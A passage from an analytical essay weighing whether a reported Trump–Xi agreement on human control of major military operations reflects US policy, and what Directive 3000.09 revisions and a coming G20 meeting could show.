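This record can support two readings. One is that the Trump administration dislikes multilateral texts and is willing to say to Xi in private what it won't sign alongside 80 other countries. This fits Trump's speech in Shenzhen and the administration's warning about centralised global control when it opposed the UN resolution on military AI. Beijing did much the same in 2024, when it declined to endorse the Seoul text but agreed to the Lima sentence. The other reading is that Bessent's words don't reflect American policy on weapons at all. The officials who negotiate in Geneva and write the Pentagon's directives work for other departments, and they have been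 moving in the opposite direction.

The update to Directive 3000.09 that Trump ordered in June could help show which reading is right. If the Shenzhen agreement is policy, later versions of the directive should require a person to authorise any major operation. This requirement would be easy to add because American commanders already authorise such operations. A revision that loosened the requirement for human judgement without mentioning the agreement would support the second reading.

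### What is left of the prediction

If the prediction is about what both governments have published, it still holds. The decision to use nuclear weapons is still the only military decision that Washington and Beijing have both said, in their own texts, humans must control. Xi's sentence in Shenzhen is broader, but he was speaking for himself and didn't name any weapon or decision.

The argument that competition leaves no room for any limit beyond nuclear launch now looks weaker as a prediction of what the two leaders will accept. If the account from Bessent, a senior member of Trump's cabinet, is accurate, they agreed on a second limit, outside nuclear war, while competing hard over chips.

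The weak version of the competition argument still mostly holds. Among conventional decisions, restraint should be easiest when starting a major operation, since by the earlier illustrative figures each country does best to keep a human in control whatever its rival does. Bessent is then right that competition has nothing to do with it, but for the same reason the promise changes nobody's plans. Evidence against the weak version would have to come from a limit on target lists or drones, where the figures favor removing human control, and even Bessent's narrower sentences don't clearly cover those.

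The promise could still reassure both governments, if each restrains itself more readily when it believes the other will. For that to happen, Beijing has to make the promise too, in a text that both its own officers and Washington can read. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and it would be enough for both governments' readouts of that meeting to include the same sentence stating the promise.
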